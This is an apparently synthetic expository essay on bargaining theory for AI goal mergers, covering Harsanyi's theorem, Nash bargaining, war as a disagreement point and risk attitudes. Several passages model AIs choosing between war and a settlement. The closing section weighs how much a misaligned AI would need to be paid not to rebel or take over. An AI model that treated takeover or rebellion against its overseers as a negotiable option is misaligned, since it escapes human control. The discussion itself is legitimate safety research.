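# Goals that resist merger into a compromise utility function

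## What it means for rival AIs to merge their goals

A merger is an arrangement in which rival AI systems jointly build, or turn themselves into, one agent that pursues an agreed combination of their goals. Each system has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system prefers. To combine their goals, the systems usually multiply each function by a weight and add the results. The new agent is built to maximize this total, called the compromise utility function. Writers on superintelligence are interested in mergers mainly because they seem to offer an alternative to war. Two systems with incompatible plans for the same resources might both do better under a common successor than in a fight. Not every pair of goals allows this, and working out which pairs do requires some theory of choice under risk and some bargaining theory.

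### Two versions of the proposal

Wei Dai (2008) put the idea forward in *trade or merge?*, posted that July on SL4, an early mailing list about the future of AI. The post begins with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they bear the costs of haggling, enforcing contracts, and missing deals because one side knows something the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on what economists call agency costs, because the people who run the merged firm have interests of their own and somebody has to keep them in line.

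Dai thought the tradeoff favors merging for AIs. Two AIs could design a third to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, then hand it all their information and physical assets. The third AI has no private interests to police, so the agency costs do not recur. Each parent only has to verify once that the new system will maximize the agreed function, which Dai judged much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. If so, any society of AIs may merge voluntarily until a single agent, a "singleton", is left. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves could each adopt the common function instead, with a trusted third party verifying the change. Dai noticed that this process might stall once only two groups remain, because there would be no third party. Dai also had a reservation about the whole argument because it treats an intelligence as an optimizer,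 a view Dai had argued against elsewhere.

War hardly enters into Dai's reasoning, but it is central to a later version by the blogger Scott Alexander. LessWrong, a discussion site, quotes that version, from the essay *The Hour I First Believed*, as its account of "values handshakes". In Alexander's story, humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in Andromeda build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. A fight could wipe out either of them. It would divert resources from paperclips and thumbtacks to weapons, it might leave the winner too weak to resist a third party, and a desperate loser might wreck the universe. Both AIs might also be able to predict the winner, in which case a war would use up a great deal to reach a result they already knew.

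Two rival superintelligences, one that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks, could sign a treaty and take half the universe each. In this arrangement, called a partition, each keeps its own goal and its own share. Alexander thinks that if they trusted each other, they would do better to merge in proportion to their strength. If the paperclip AI has a 60 percent chance of winning a conflict, the merged successor pursues paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". The successor can put every resource to its best use without any trading, and it presents a united front to outsiders. There is a problem with the weights in this mix, but it becomes clear only when one works through the arithmetic.

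### Why a weighted sum

Two AIs could in principle give their successor some other instruction, such as to take turns, or to do the best it can for whichever party is worse off. The case for the sum comes from a theorem about ethics, and the theorem rests on expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty. On this account an agent ranks gambles by their expected utility: the utility of each possible outcome times its probability, added up. Four axioms are enough to guarantee that an agent's preferences have this form. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list them, and in plain words they come to this:

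- Completeness: of any two gambles, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other. It never simply fails to compare them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats a sure Y when the chance of X is high enough, and loses to a sure Y when the chance of X is low enough.
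- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of some third thing into both.

An agent's utilities come from its choices. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk imagine someone who likes bananas most and coconuts least. A banana gets utility 1 and a coconut 0. If this person is indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble with probability p of a banana and otherwise a coconut, the strawberry's utility is p. The same test works on an AI that wants paperclips. It chooses between half of the available resources for certain and a gamble that yields all of them or nothing. If it is indifferent when the chance of getting everything is 0.5, its utility is linear in resources, so half is worth half as much as all. If it requires a chance of 0.7, it is risk-averse. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so multiplying all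 of an agent's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change its preferences.

The economist John Harsanyi applied this apparatus to morality. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered someone who ranks prospects for a whole society. Put the merged AI in that person's place and the theorem runs as follows. Suppose that every party satisfies the four axioms, that the merged agent satisfies them too, and that the merged agent respects unanimity: where every party finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the merged agent, and if in addition some party strictly prefers it, so does the merged agent. Then the merged agent's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs,

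U = w_A · u_A + w_B · u_B,

give or take a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. It takes a good outcome for each party, a for A and b for B, and assigns each party's worst outcome a utility of 0. It then compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives A outcome a and B outcome b, and tails gives both their worst. In the second, heads gives A outcome a and B its worst, and tails gives B outcome b and A its worst. Each party has the same even chance of its good outcome in both tosses, so each is indifferent between them, and by unanimity the merged agent is too. Half the value of "a and b together" therefore equals half the value of "a alone" plus half the value of "b alone", so the values add. The value of "a alone" can depend only on A's preferences, since B gets its worst outcome throughout, so it equals A's utility times a fixed number,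 which is A's weight.

The merged agent gives up any concern for whether the parties win and lose together or one wins when the other loses. Some philosophers and economists consider this indifference ethically wrong and reject the independence axiom because of it. Two AIs planning a merger have a more practical reason to hesitate. They clearly want a successor that respects their unanimous preferences, because otherwise some other design would suit them both better, but they do not always want one that obeys independence.

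The theorem also leaves the weights open. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) shows that the limits on them depend on which version of the unanimity condition is used. If the merged agent only has to be indifferent whenever all the parties are, a weight can be negative, and the successor might work against one of its makers. If it has to find a gamble at least as good whenever all of them do, no weight is negative. The strict version, used above, makes every weight positive. None of the versions determines how large the weights are, and since the units of utility are arbitrary, a ratio like 60 to 40 has no meaning until the units are fixed. Doubling all of A's utilities and halving A's weight produces the same agent. Amartya Sen objected, as Mongin reports, that weights which depend on the choice of utility functions are no foundation for utilitarianism, which counts everyone equally.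 This objection has some force in ethics, but rival AIs have not promised each other equality, and the weights are what they have to negotiate.

The weighted sum also appears when no one builds a joint successor. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies agents that cooperate across great distances without communicating. They should aim for a Pareto optimal outcome, in which no change could make one of them better off without making another worse off. The paper shows that they reach such an outcome only if they all maximize the same weighted sum. With different weights, they would trade one good for another at different rates. Suppose that one AI gives up two thumbtacks for each extra paperclip and another gives up only one. If the first makes one fewer paperclip and the second makes one more, the number of paperclips stays the same and there is an extra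 thumbtack. A single merged agent cannot miss gains like this, as separate agents with different weights do.

### What war leaves to bargain over

Neither AI will accept a merger that leaves it worse off than it would be without one. In bargaining theory, the disagreement point is the result each party expects if talks fail. For rival superintelligences, the natural candidate is the expected result of war.

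The political scientist James Fearon worked out what this implies for states. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why states fight when war destroys things both sides want, so that some settlement beforehand would have left both better off. Fearon treated war as a costly lottery. If A wins with probability p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B in the same units as the prize, A expects p − c_A from fighting and B expects 1 − p − c_B. Both sides therefore do better with any peaceful division that gives A more than p − c_A and less than p + c_B. This bargaining range exists whenever war costs anything. In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100, but they can instead go to war for $20 each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

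*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies a slightly different version of the model to conflict between AIs and humans, in which war destroys a fraction d of the resources and the victor takes the rest. Goldstein's numbers also work for two AIs. Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 1, each would win a war with probability 0.5, war destroys 0.2 of the resources, and both have linear utility. In this base case, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from war. A prefers peace if its share is above 0.4, and B prefers peace if A's share is below 0.6, since B then gets more than 0.4. Both therefore prefer any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war.

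The width of that range, 0.2, is the share that war would have destroyed. A's acceptable share runs from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), and the difference between the two is d whatever the odds. (Goldstein prints the upper end as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what B expects from war, and A can have everything except that.) Changing the odds of victory only moves the range up or down. If A's chance were only 0.3, for example, the range would run from 0.24 to 0.44.

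Fearon relied on three assumptions and thought none of them very strong. There is a true probability of victory, and both sides know that there is, even if they estimate it differently. Neither side likes risk for its own sake, so that each would take half of the prize for certain at least as gladly as an even chance of all or nothing. And the prize divides finely enough for some division to land inside the range. (Rational agents can still end up at war when all three hold, for instance because they bluff about their strength or cannot trust each other's promises.)

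The defense of these assumptions depends on what states are like. Fearon compares a leader who loved such gambles to a compulsive gambler, who would eventually lose the state, and doubts that many such leaders have existed. Most disputes between states have several dimensions, and side payments or a random draw can divide what looks indivisible. Fearon also sets aside states that "enjoy the activity of fighting for its own sake". These points are reasonable for governments that want to keep their territory and stay in power. They apply to an AI only if its goal resembles a government's in these respects, and the goal of making paperclips, or of coming first, may not.

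### From a settlement to weights

Every share between 0.4 and 0.6 beats war in the base case, but the two AIs will disagree about which to choose. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) sets out a few conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. It should leave no way to make both parties better off. If the parties would choose some outcome from a large set, they should still choose it from a smaller set that contains it. When the situation is symmetrical, they should gain equally, which is how Nash expresses equal bargaining skill. The choice should not depend on the arbitrary units of utility. The only rule that meets all of these conditions is to choose the outcome that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point. The possible outcomes include lotteries, and Nash remarks that a fair bargain may be an agreement to let chance decide who benefits.

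In the base case the product is (x − 0.4)(0.6 − x), where x is A's share, and it is largest at x = 0.5. Each AI gets 0.1 more than it expects from war. If A's chance of winning is 0.6 instead, war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. Nash's rule divides the 0.2 that peace saves equally between them, giving them 0.58 and 0.42. Alexander's proposal, to divide in proportion to the chance of victory, would give them 0.60 and 0.40. Both divisions beat war, and the stronger AI will argue for Alexander's. Treutlein compares Nash's rule with a rival one and calls Nash's a plausible focal point, which seems about the right level of confidence. A focal point is a solution that parties might settle on because each expects the other to think of it.

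Weighting the utilities 0.6 and 0.4, however, does not produce a 60-40 split of the resources. Suppose that A and B agree on 60-40 and build a successor with those weights. With linear utilities it maximizes 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), which simplifies to 0.4 + 0.2x and is highest when x is 1, so the successor makes only paperclips. Any weight for A above one half has the same effect, and any weight below one half gives everything to B. At equal weights all divisions tie, so the successor ranks 90-10 and 50-50 equally. In the base case, then, a weighted sum permits the fair settlement without singling it out, and the parties have to write the division into their agreement separately, as a tie-breaking rule or a plain partition.

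Alexander's mix works only if each AI gets diminishing returns from its share. If each AI's utility is the logarithm of its share, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce a 60-40 division. If it is the square root, the same weights produce roughly a 69-31 division, and a 60-40 division requires weights of about 0.55 and 0.45.

It also helps if the resources differ, so that some of them serve one goal better than the other. In a small example from Nash, Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, and they value these things differently. The pen, for instance, is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Under Nash's rule, Bill trades the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. A merged agent would choose the same trade if it gave Bill's utility a weight of 5 and Jack's a weight of 12, so that each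 party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain. This follows from Nash's proof, which shows that when the utilities are rescaled so that each party's gain at the solution equals 1, no available outcome gives a larger sum of utilities. In this example, any weight for Jack between two and three times Bill's gives the same trade, but other weights can give quite different ones.

| Weight on Bill : weight on Jack | Bill receives | Jack receives | Bill's gain | Jack's gain |
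|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 : 12 | pen, toy, knife | book, whip, ball, bat | 12 | 5 |
| 1 : 1 (goods of equal value stay put) | pen, toy, knife | book | 18 | 0 |
| 3 : 2 | pen, toy, knife, hat | book | 20 | −2 |

With equal weights, Jack gains nothing from the merger, and at 60-40 in Bill's favor he would do better without a deal. Treutlein warns more generally against skipping the bargaining and adding up utility functions that have been put on a common scale, say by giving them the same variance. This ignores the disagreement point, so it can leave a party worse off than with no deal. It is safer to first find a settlement everybody would sign and then look for weights that reproduce it.

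### Four questions, and three ways to fail

The base case is kind to mergers because of what it takes for granted about A and B. For any other pair of goals, one has to ask:

1. How does the agent rank gambles? A and B value a certain half exactly as much as an even chance of everything. An agent that likes long odds, or that cares only about reaching some threshold, may value war quite differently.
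2. Does its utility fall when the rival gains? A cares about its own share and is indifferent to B's. An agent that wants to outrank its rival, or to hurt it, loses something by every concession.
3. Does it refuse some trade-offs at any price? Harsanyi called the continuity axiom almost trivial. An agent with a lexical priority, for which any gain on one goal outweighs every possible gain on another, violates it, and no finite weight can express such a ranking.
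4. Does its utility have a limit? In the base case nobody can get more than 1 or less than 0. Where there is no such limit, a minute chance of an enormous outcome can swamp everything else in the sum, including the whole of the other party's goal.

A merger can fail at different stages, depending on which of these questions has an awkward answer. There may be no settlement that both parties prefer to war. The bargaining range is then empty, and designing the successor more cleverly won't help, because whatever the terms, at least one party would rather fight than accept them.

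It may also be that a good settlement exists and no weighted sum represents it. Two months after proposing mergers, Dai found a case of this kind. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, describes one AI that gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise, and another that has the same attitude to staples. They cannot both succeed. They can easily both fail, through an equal partition or through a war that devastates them both. An even chance for each goal would suit them. But a successor that maximizes the sum of their utilities has no use for an even chance. It pursues whichever goal is likelier to succeed, by however small a margin, and the AI with the worse prospects, knowing this in advance, refuses to merge. Under the standard axioms a gamble between two outcomes can never be better than both of them, and a successor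 that thought otherwise is just what this pair requires. (Differences in belief, Dai adds, can cause the same trouble as differences in goals.)

Dai concluded that the standard notion of rationality is inadequate for agents that represent groups. A less drastic response is for the two AIs to hold the draw themselves and then build a successor with the winner's goal. Whether they would prefer this to war depends on how destructive the war would be. In the base case, the victor keeps 80 percent of the resources, which is above the 60 percent threshold, so each AI's expected utility from fighting would be 0.5, the same as from the draw. With these two goals, there would then be no settlement that both AIs prefer to war.

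Finally, the parties may agree on terms, find weights that express them, and build the successor, but the merged goal may still not last. Dai's proposal takes little effort because each parent inspects the new agent only once, during construction. That inspection is worth little to a party that expects the successor to revise its goal later. Such a party will value the merger less than its agreed weight would suggest, and perhaps less than war.

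## Sharply different attitudes to risk

A rival can keep the peace only by offering an AI something the AI values more than its chance of winning a war. The value of that chance depends on how the AI ranks gambles. In the base case both AIs have linear utility, so each values war at its average yield, 0.4 of the resources. An AI with curved utility may demand much more or much less than that.

### How curvature sets the price of peace

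Suppose an AI with a share x of the resources has utility x^a, where a is positive. If a is below 1, each additional unit is worth less than the one before, so the AI is risk-averse. If a is above 1, each additional unit is worth more, so the AI prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average payoff.

War gives the AI an even chance of 0.8 and otherwise nothing, so its expected utility from war is 0.5 × 0.8^a. The sure share that is worth exactly as much is therefore

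s = 0.8 × 0.5^(1/a).

Any peaceful division has to give the AI more than s. The table shows the consequences when two AIs with the same exponent face each other.

| Exponent a | Sure share worth as much as war | Divisions both prefer to war (A's share) | Utility of war | Utility of an even split | Utility of a fair draw for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
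| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.57 | none | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Two cautious AIs have a bargaining range three times as wide as in the base case because they dislike war's uncertainty, even though war destroys no more than before. Two bold AIs with a = 2 each need at least 0.57, which adds up to 1.13, more than the 1 available. At an exponent of about 1.47, each AI needs exactly half, and above that no sure split satisfies both.

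That threshold depends on how destructive war is. If war destroyed 30 percent of the resources instead of 20, two AIs with a = 2 would narrowly prefer an even split to war. If it destroyed half or more, they would prefer an even split for any exponent, because the winner would get no more than half.

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a bold agent that believes the value of a happy brain grows with the square of the brain's size. If M is all the matter the agent could ever reach, it values half of M for certain at M²/4 and an even chance of all of M at M²/2, so it prefers the gamble. Tomasik's comparison leaves out losses from fighting, but the agent would still prefer the gamble with a 20 percent loss, as the last row of the table shows.

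Tomasik thinks agents of this type are rare, and most of the essay is about the opposite case. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to remove the suffering in them. If they fight, each side has an even chance of total victory, which it values at 100, so fighting has an expected value of 50. But the ecologists care most about diversity and large animals, and the welfarists can start with the insects that the ecologists would miss least, so a compromise might be worth 60 to each side. Returns diminish because both sides address their most important concerns first.

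A similar argument applies to AIs. Yass (2024), in *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, points out that agents normally take their best opportunities first and then run out of them, which is a general reason to expect diminishing returns. But designers who train a system by reinforcement may need to reward small late advances more steeply to keep it improving, which could push its utility toward increasing returns. Yass doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger. One commenter on the essay expects that people will rarely have to bargain with risk-seeking agents, because an agent that keeps staking everything will almost always lose everything first. This is less reassuring if a risk-seeking AI gets very few chances to stake everything and wins the first.

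### Drawing lots instead of fighting

Two AIs with a = 2 cannot agree on a sure division, but they still have a way to avoid war. A fair draw for all of the resources is worth 0.5 to each of them, against 0.32 from fighting. The draw gives each AI the same chance of victory as the war would, and the winner gets 1 instead of 0.8. Any AI that ranks gambles by expected utility and would rather have everything than 0.8 therefore prefers the draw, whatever the shape of its curve. (Dai's paperclip and staple AIs don't qualify, since 0.8 already satisfies the winner.)

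The draw can be uneven. Two AIs with a = 2 would both prefer it to war whenever A's chance of winning is between 0.32 and 0.68. For two AIs with a = 0.5, the acceptable range is only 0.45 to 0.55, and both would much prefer an even split to a draw. A commenter on Yass's essay suggests that extremely bold agents might flip a coin weighted by their relative power, with the loser handing over everything. This would require someone to enforce the handover.

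A taste for gambling doesn't by itself make war the best option. Fearon set risk-loving leaders aside as rare, and his model needs to exclude them if the only possible settlement is a sure division. Excluding them matters much less if the sides can also settle by lottery.

### A bold AI against a cautious one

A merger is harder when the two sides have different curves. Let A have a = 2 and B have a = 0.5. A accepts no share below about 0.57 and B accepts any share above 0.2, so A's share can range from about 0.57 to 0.8. This range is slightly wider than in the base case, and all of it gives A more than half. Tomasik suggests dividing things roughly according to each side's chance of winning, but A would rather fight than accept an equal division, even though the chances are equal. Among the sure divisions, Nash's rule (the largest product of gains over war) gives A about 0.69.

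If the two AIs settle by a lottery for everything, the advantage moves from A to B. A prefers the lottery to war if its chance of winning is above 0.32. B dislikes risk and needs a chance of at least 0.45, so both accept the lottery when A's chance is between 0.32 and 0.55. In most of that range, B is more likely to win. A cautious AI will accept a small share if it is certain, but it needs better odds than a bolder one to enter a lottery.

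They can do better still by combining a division with a draw. Yass tells a story about two friends, cautious Amicus and bold Vespasian, who will either both have 10 pieces of gold or both have 40. They agree that Vespasian will give money to Amicus if they turn out poor, and that Amicus will give the same amount to Vespasian if they turn out rich. This leaves Amicus with less risk and Vespasian with more, as each prefers. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the sum is 10, and Amicus's utility is the square root of what he holds while Vespasian's is the square, the pact raises Amicus's expected utility from 4.7 to 5.0 and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,250.

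A and B can make a similar exchange. Suppose they agree to a draw with a 62 percent chance that A gets eight ninths of the resources and B gets one ninth, and a 38 percent chance that B gets everything. A's expected utility is then 0.49, compared with 0.48 from a sure share of 0.69. B's is 0.59, compared with 0.55 from a sure share of 0.31. B accepts the risk because its average share rises from 0.31 to 0.45, and even the worse outcome leaves it with a ninth of the resources, which gives it a third of the utility of having them all. A's average share falls by the same amount, but A accepts this in exchange for a chance of having nearly everything.

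### Whether caution is a weakness in bargaining

In the mixed pair, the cautious AI does badly when the division is certain. *Risk Aversion and Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler, 1981) shows more generally that replacing a player with a more risk-averse version of that player never reduces what Nash's rule gives the opponent.

For example, suppose two players divide 1 unit, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. With linear utilities, Nash's rule gives each of them half. If A's utility is instead the square root of its share x, and B's is still linear, the product √x · (1 − x) is largest when A gets a third. A small share already gives A most of the utility it could get, so A has a lot to lose from a breakdown and not much to gain from holding out.

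When the alternative is war, a cautious AI has an additional handicap because it values war less. In the base case, a cautious AI with a = 0.5 bargaining against a linear one can get between 0.2 and 0.6, and Nash's rule gives it about 0.385. This is less than the 0.4 it would get on average by fighting, but the cautious AI still prefers it.

However, the result assumes that both players maximize expected utility and that they bargain over riskless outcomes, such as quantities of a good. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, extended the analysis to agreements that include lotteries. If an agreement might leave a player worse off than no agreement, a more risk-averse player has to be offered better terms to accept it. This happens to B in the draw for everything. Roth and Rothblum also worked out when risk aversion helps,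 hurts or makes no difference, but only for games in which the outcome of disagreement is certain, unlike that of a war between evenly matched AIs.

The result is less secure outside Nash's framework. Martin Osborne, an economist, studied a bargaining model in which each side chooses when to give in without knowing everything about the other. In that model, a player's greater risk aversion can harm the opponent, and a player may want to seem more risk-averse than it is. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On Risk Aversion and Bargaining Outcomes*, reexamined the question with a theory in which agents distort probabilities instead of having curved utility. Safra and Zilcha had already shown in 1993 that the effect can go either way for a broad family of such theories. For rival AIs, it seems safe to conclude only that the less risk-averse one will probably get more if they are negotiating a riskless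 division and can see each other's utility functions.

An AI that expects this has a reason to make itself more willing to take risks before negotiations begin. If both AIs do so, they may push their exponents past 1.47, leaving no sure division that both would accept.

### When a weighted sum gives one side everything

A treaty could specify any of these settlements, but a merger requires a single goal. In the base case, a weight of 0.6 gave A everything, and equal weights left every split tied. This is because the successor compares how much the next unit would add if it went to A or to B. With linear goals and a larger weight for A, the next unit always adds more if it goes to A, however much each already has, so the successor never has a reason to switch to B.

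If both AIs have diminishing returns, the successor divides the resources at the point where another unit would add as much to the weighted sum whichever AI received it. If both have increasing returns, the problem is worse than in the linear case, because every unit that A receives makes the next unit more valuable to A. For two AIs with a = 2 and equal weights, the sum is x² + (1 − x)², where x is A's share. This equals 1 when either AI has everything and only 0.5 when they share equally, so the successor is indifferent between giving everything to A and giving everything to B. The parties can get the settlement they wanted by instructing it to break the tie with a fair draw. With unequal weights, the successor gives everything to the AI with the larger weight.

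The mixed pair is the most troublesome. Both AIs prefer a sure division to war only when A's share is between 0.57 and 0.8, and no weighted sum of x² and √(1 − x) has its maximum in that range. If A's weight is less than about 0.84 times B's, the successor gives everything to B, and A would rather have fought. If A's weight is larger than that, the successor gives A at least eight ninths. B then gets at most 0.11 and would rather have fought, because it wants at least 0.2.

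The one exception is the exact weight at which the two extremes tie. At that weight, the parties can add an instruction to draw lots between "everything to B" and "eight ninths to A", which is the combined settlement described earlier. This merger is possible in principle, but the added instruction, rather than the goal, determines how the resources are divided. A tiny error in estimating either utility function breaks the tie, and the successor then gives nearly everything to one side. A partition with A's share set at 0.69 would be less efficient in theory but much less sensitive to such errors.

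### Hybrid goods and shared goods

All of this assumes that a unit of resources serves only one of the two goals. Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, published *Convergence and Compromise* in 2025. In it, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill discuss hybrid goods, which serve two goals at once. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could split the available worlds. If they instead built a single society whose members were both very blissful and very wise, each group might get nearly everything it wanted.

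Suppose a unit of the hybrid good is worth a fraction h of a unit spent entirely on either goal. If A and B have linear utilities and their successor makes only the hybrid, each gets h. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum is also h, while serving only one party gives a sum equal to that party's weight. The successor therefore makes the hybrid whenever h exceeds the larger weight. If h is 0.9, any weight for A between 0.1 and 0.9 gives the same result, so the parties no longer have to set the weights exactly. Two bold AIs with a = 2 also prefer the hybrid to war if h is above 0.57, and to a fair draw if h is above 0.71.

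But good hybrids may be hard to find, especially where they are most needed. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect little from them when both views are linear in resources and each has one very specific best use for them. Similar goals may even be harder to combine than dissimilar ones. In their example, Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different deities, and no activity counts as worshipping both. Either of them would find it easier to trade with Claudia, who cares about the environment. A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI seem to be in much the same position as Annie and Bob, because they want to make similar things from the same metal, and an object that is half paperclip and half thumbtack might count as neither.

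The possible gain is also limited. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that two linear parties with equal shares can at most double what they have, even if the hybrid is almost perfect for both. A hundredfold gain would require a good that is nearly ideal for a hundred value systems.

The same essay proposes a different remedy, spending the resources on something everyone values a little. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with flourishing civilizations, which everyone values a thousandth as much. Acting alone, they all choose the simulations. If they all switch to civilizations, each person gets a million galaxies' worth of something a thousandth as valuable, which makes everyone a thousand times better off. With linear utilities and equal shares, the trade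 is worthwhile whenever the number of parties exceeds the ratio of the private value to the shared value.

For two AIs this number is 2, so each would have to value the shared good more than half as much as its own. If the alternative were war, more than 0.4 times as much would be enough. A shared good valued that highly is effectively a hybrid good. The remedy is nearly useless for two parties, though it is powerful for mergers among thousands or millions.

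Where it does apply, a merger has the advantage over a treaty of preventing free-riding. Forethought worries that under a treaty each party would like the others to contribute to the shared good while it keeps its own galaxy, and that a party might even modify itself to stop valuing the good. After a merger, the successor already holds everyone's resources, so no party can withhold its share. But the parties still need to have some goal in common, and they need to respond to the bargain by devoting more resources to that goal. People who always devote a fixed fraction of their resources to each kind of good, as human behavior sometimes suggests, would not respond this way.

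### AIs that break the independence axiom

So far an AI's attitude to risk has been a matter of how its utility curves. Some agents have a different kind of attitude, in which the probabilities themselves count for more or less than their face value. The economist John Quiggin developed a theory of this kind in 1982, now known as rank-dependent utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak defended a closely related one, risk-weighted utility, as a rational way to choose in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). For a gamble that gives a better outcome with probability p and a worse one otherwise, both theories assign the value

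u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where r is a function that turns the probability into a decision weight. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent gives good outcomes less weight than their probability.

An AI with r(p) = p² and linear utility values an even chance of everything at 0.5² = 0.25 and war at 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. An ordinary AI with a = 0.5 gives these gambles the same values, so a rival that had seen only such choices could not tell the two apart. The rival wouldn't need to tell them apart to negotiate a sure division of the resources, because two AIs of either type have a bargaining range from 0.2 to 0.8.

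The difference appears when the gambles become more complicated. The AI with r(p) = p² prefers a sure 0.3 to a 50 percent chance of everything. Mixing the same 50 percent chance of everything into both options reverses that preference. The first option becomes an even chance of 1 or 0.3, worth 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.475, and the second becomes a 75 percent chance of everything, worth 0.75² = 0.5625. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

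This matters for a merger because independence forces the successor's utility to be a sum. The first step of Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof still works when the parties have r(p) = p². Both parties are indifferent between a coin toss in which they win or lose together and one in which exactly one of them wins, so a successor that respects unanimity is indifferent too. The next step calculates the value of each toss by adding half the value of each outcome, which is valid only if the successor obeys independence. A successor that respects unanimity can't obey it, because when B's outcome is the same whatever happens, the successor has to rank gambles as A does, and A's rankings violate independence.

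Giving the successor the same attitude to risk as its makers doesn't help. Suppose "A wins alone" and "B wins alone" each have a value of 1 to the successor. The toss where exactly one of them wins is then worth 1. The toss where they win or lose together has to be worth the same, and since r(0.5) is a quarter, "both win" must have a value of 4. Now suppose each AI has a 75 percent chance of winning. If they win and lose together, the gamble is worth 0.5625 × 4 = 2.25. If they never both lose, both win half of the time and exactly one wins the other half. That gamble is worth 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75, so the successor prefers the first gamble even though A and B are each indifferent between the two.

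The two parties could build a successor that calculates how much each of them values a gamble and then takes a weighted sum of the two valuations. This successor would respect unanimity, but so would one that multiplied the valuations, and Harsanyi's argument no longer gives any reason to prefer the sum.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, prove that under three fairly weak conditions, the way individuals rank their own prospects determines how the group should rank gambles. The result does not assume expected utility, and individuals' preferences can violate completeness, continuity and independence. Roughly, the group ranks a gamble as an individual would if they had an equal chance of being in anyone's position. Suppose two parties both have r(p) = p² and linear utility. Giving everything to one of them is then like an even chance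 of getting everything, which is worth 0.25, while an even split is worth 0.5. The group therefore chooses the even split, whereas an ordinary weighted sum would rank the two options equally.

The theorem doesn't apply to rival AIs, though it would be very useful to them if it did. McCarthy and colleagues count everyone equally and assume that everyone shares a single ranking, which covers comparisons between people as well as choices within one life. This is a natural starting point for ethics, but a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI have no such common ranking, may differ in strength, and may have different attitudes to risk. For example, the theorem doesn't cover A and B if A has r(p) = p² and B maximizes expected utility.

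### Training AIs to be risk-averse

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes that developers make AIs risk-averse so that they would settle for less in deals with humans. Suppose an AI has a goal its developers didn't intend and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe. If its utility is linear in resources, humans would have to offer it more than half of the universe to keep it from rebelling. Such an offer would give away a great deal, and it would be dangerous and hard to believe.

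Thornley and MacAskill suggest training AIs to approximate the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including expected future payments. Utility starts at 0 and can never exceed 1. Assume that a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing, that a successful one brings it immense wealth, and that it sees a 51 percent chance that humans will keep their promise to pay. Rebellion is worth 0.5. Cooperation for a payment x is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10 percent a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day.

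More generally, if q is the chance of payment and p the chance of a successful rebellion, the payment must exceed 100 × ln(q / (q − p)) dollars. With q at 0.9 and p at 0.5, the threshold is only $81. If q isn't greater than p, no amount is enough. Once an offer is above a few hundred dollars, the AI cares hardly at all about its size but a great deal about its reliability.

Unlike the square root, this form of utility has an upper limit, so a large enough prize can't make up for a low probability. It also leads an AI to take the same gambles whether it is rich or poor, which the square root doesn't. Thornley and MacAskill prefer it to rank-dependent utility because it satisfies all the standard axioms. An AI that follows rank-dependent utility can be led through a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.

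One objection is that a sensible AI would not stay this risk-averse. It prefers a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the universe, and might decide on reflection that this is foolish. Thornley and MacAskill agree that the preference looks unwise, but they see no argument that would persuade the AI to change it, since its preferences are consistent. Some risk-averse agents accept a gamble if they can repeat it often enough, but this AI rejects any set of independent gambles if it would reject each one individually.

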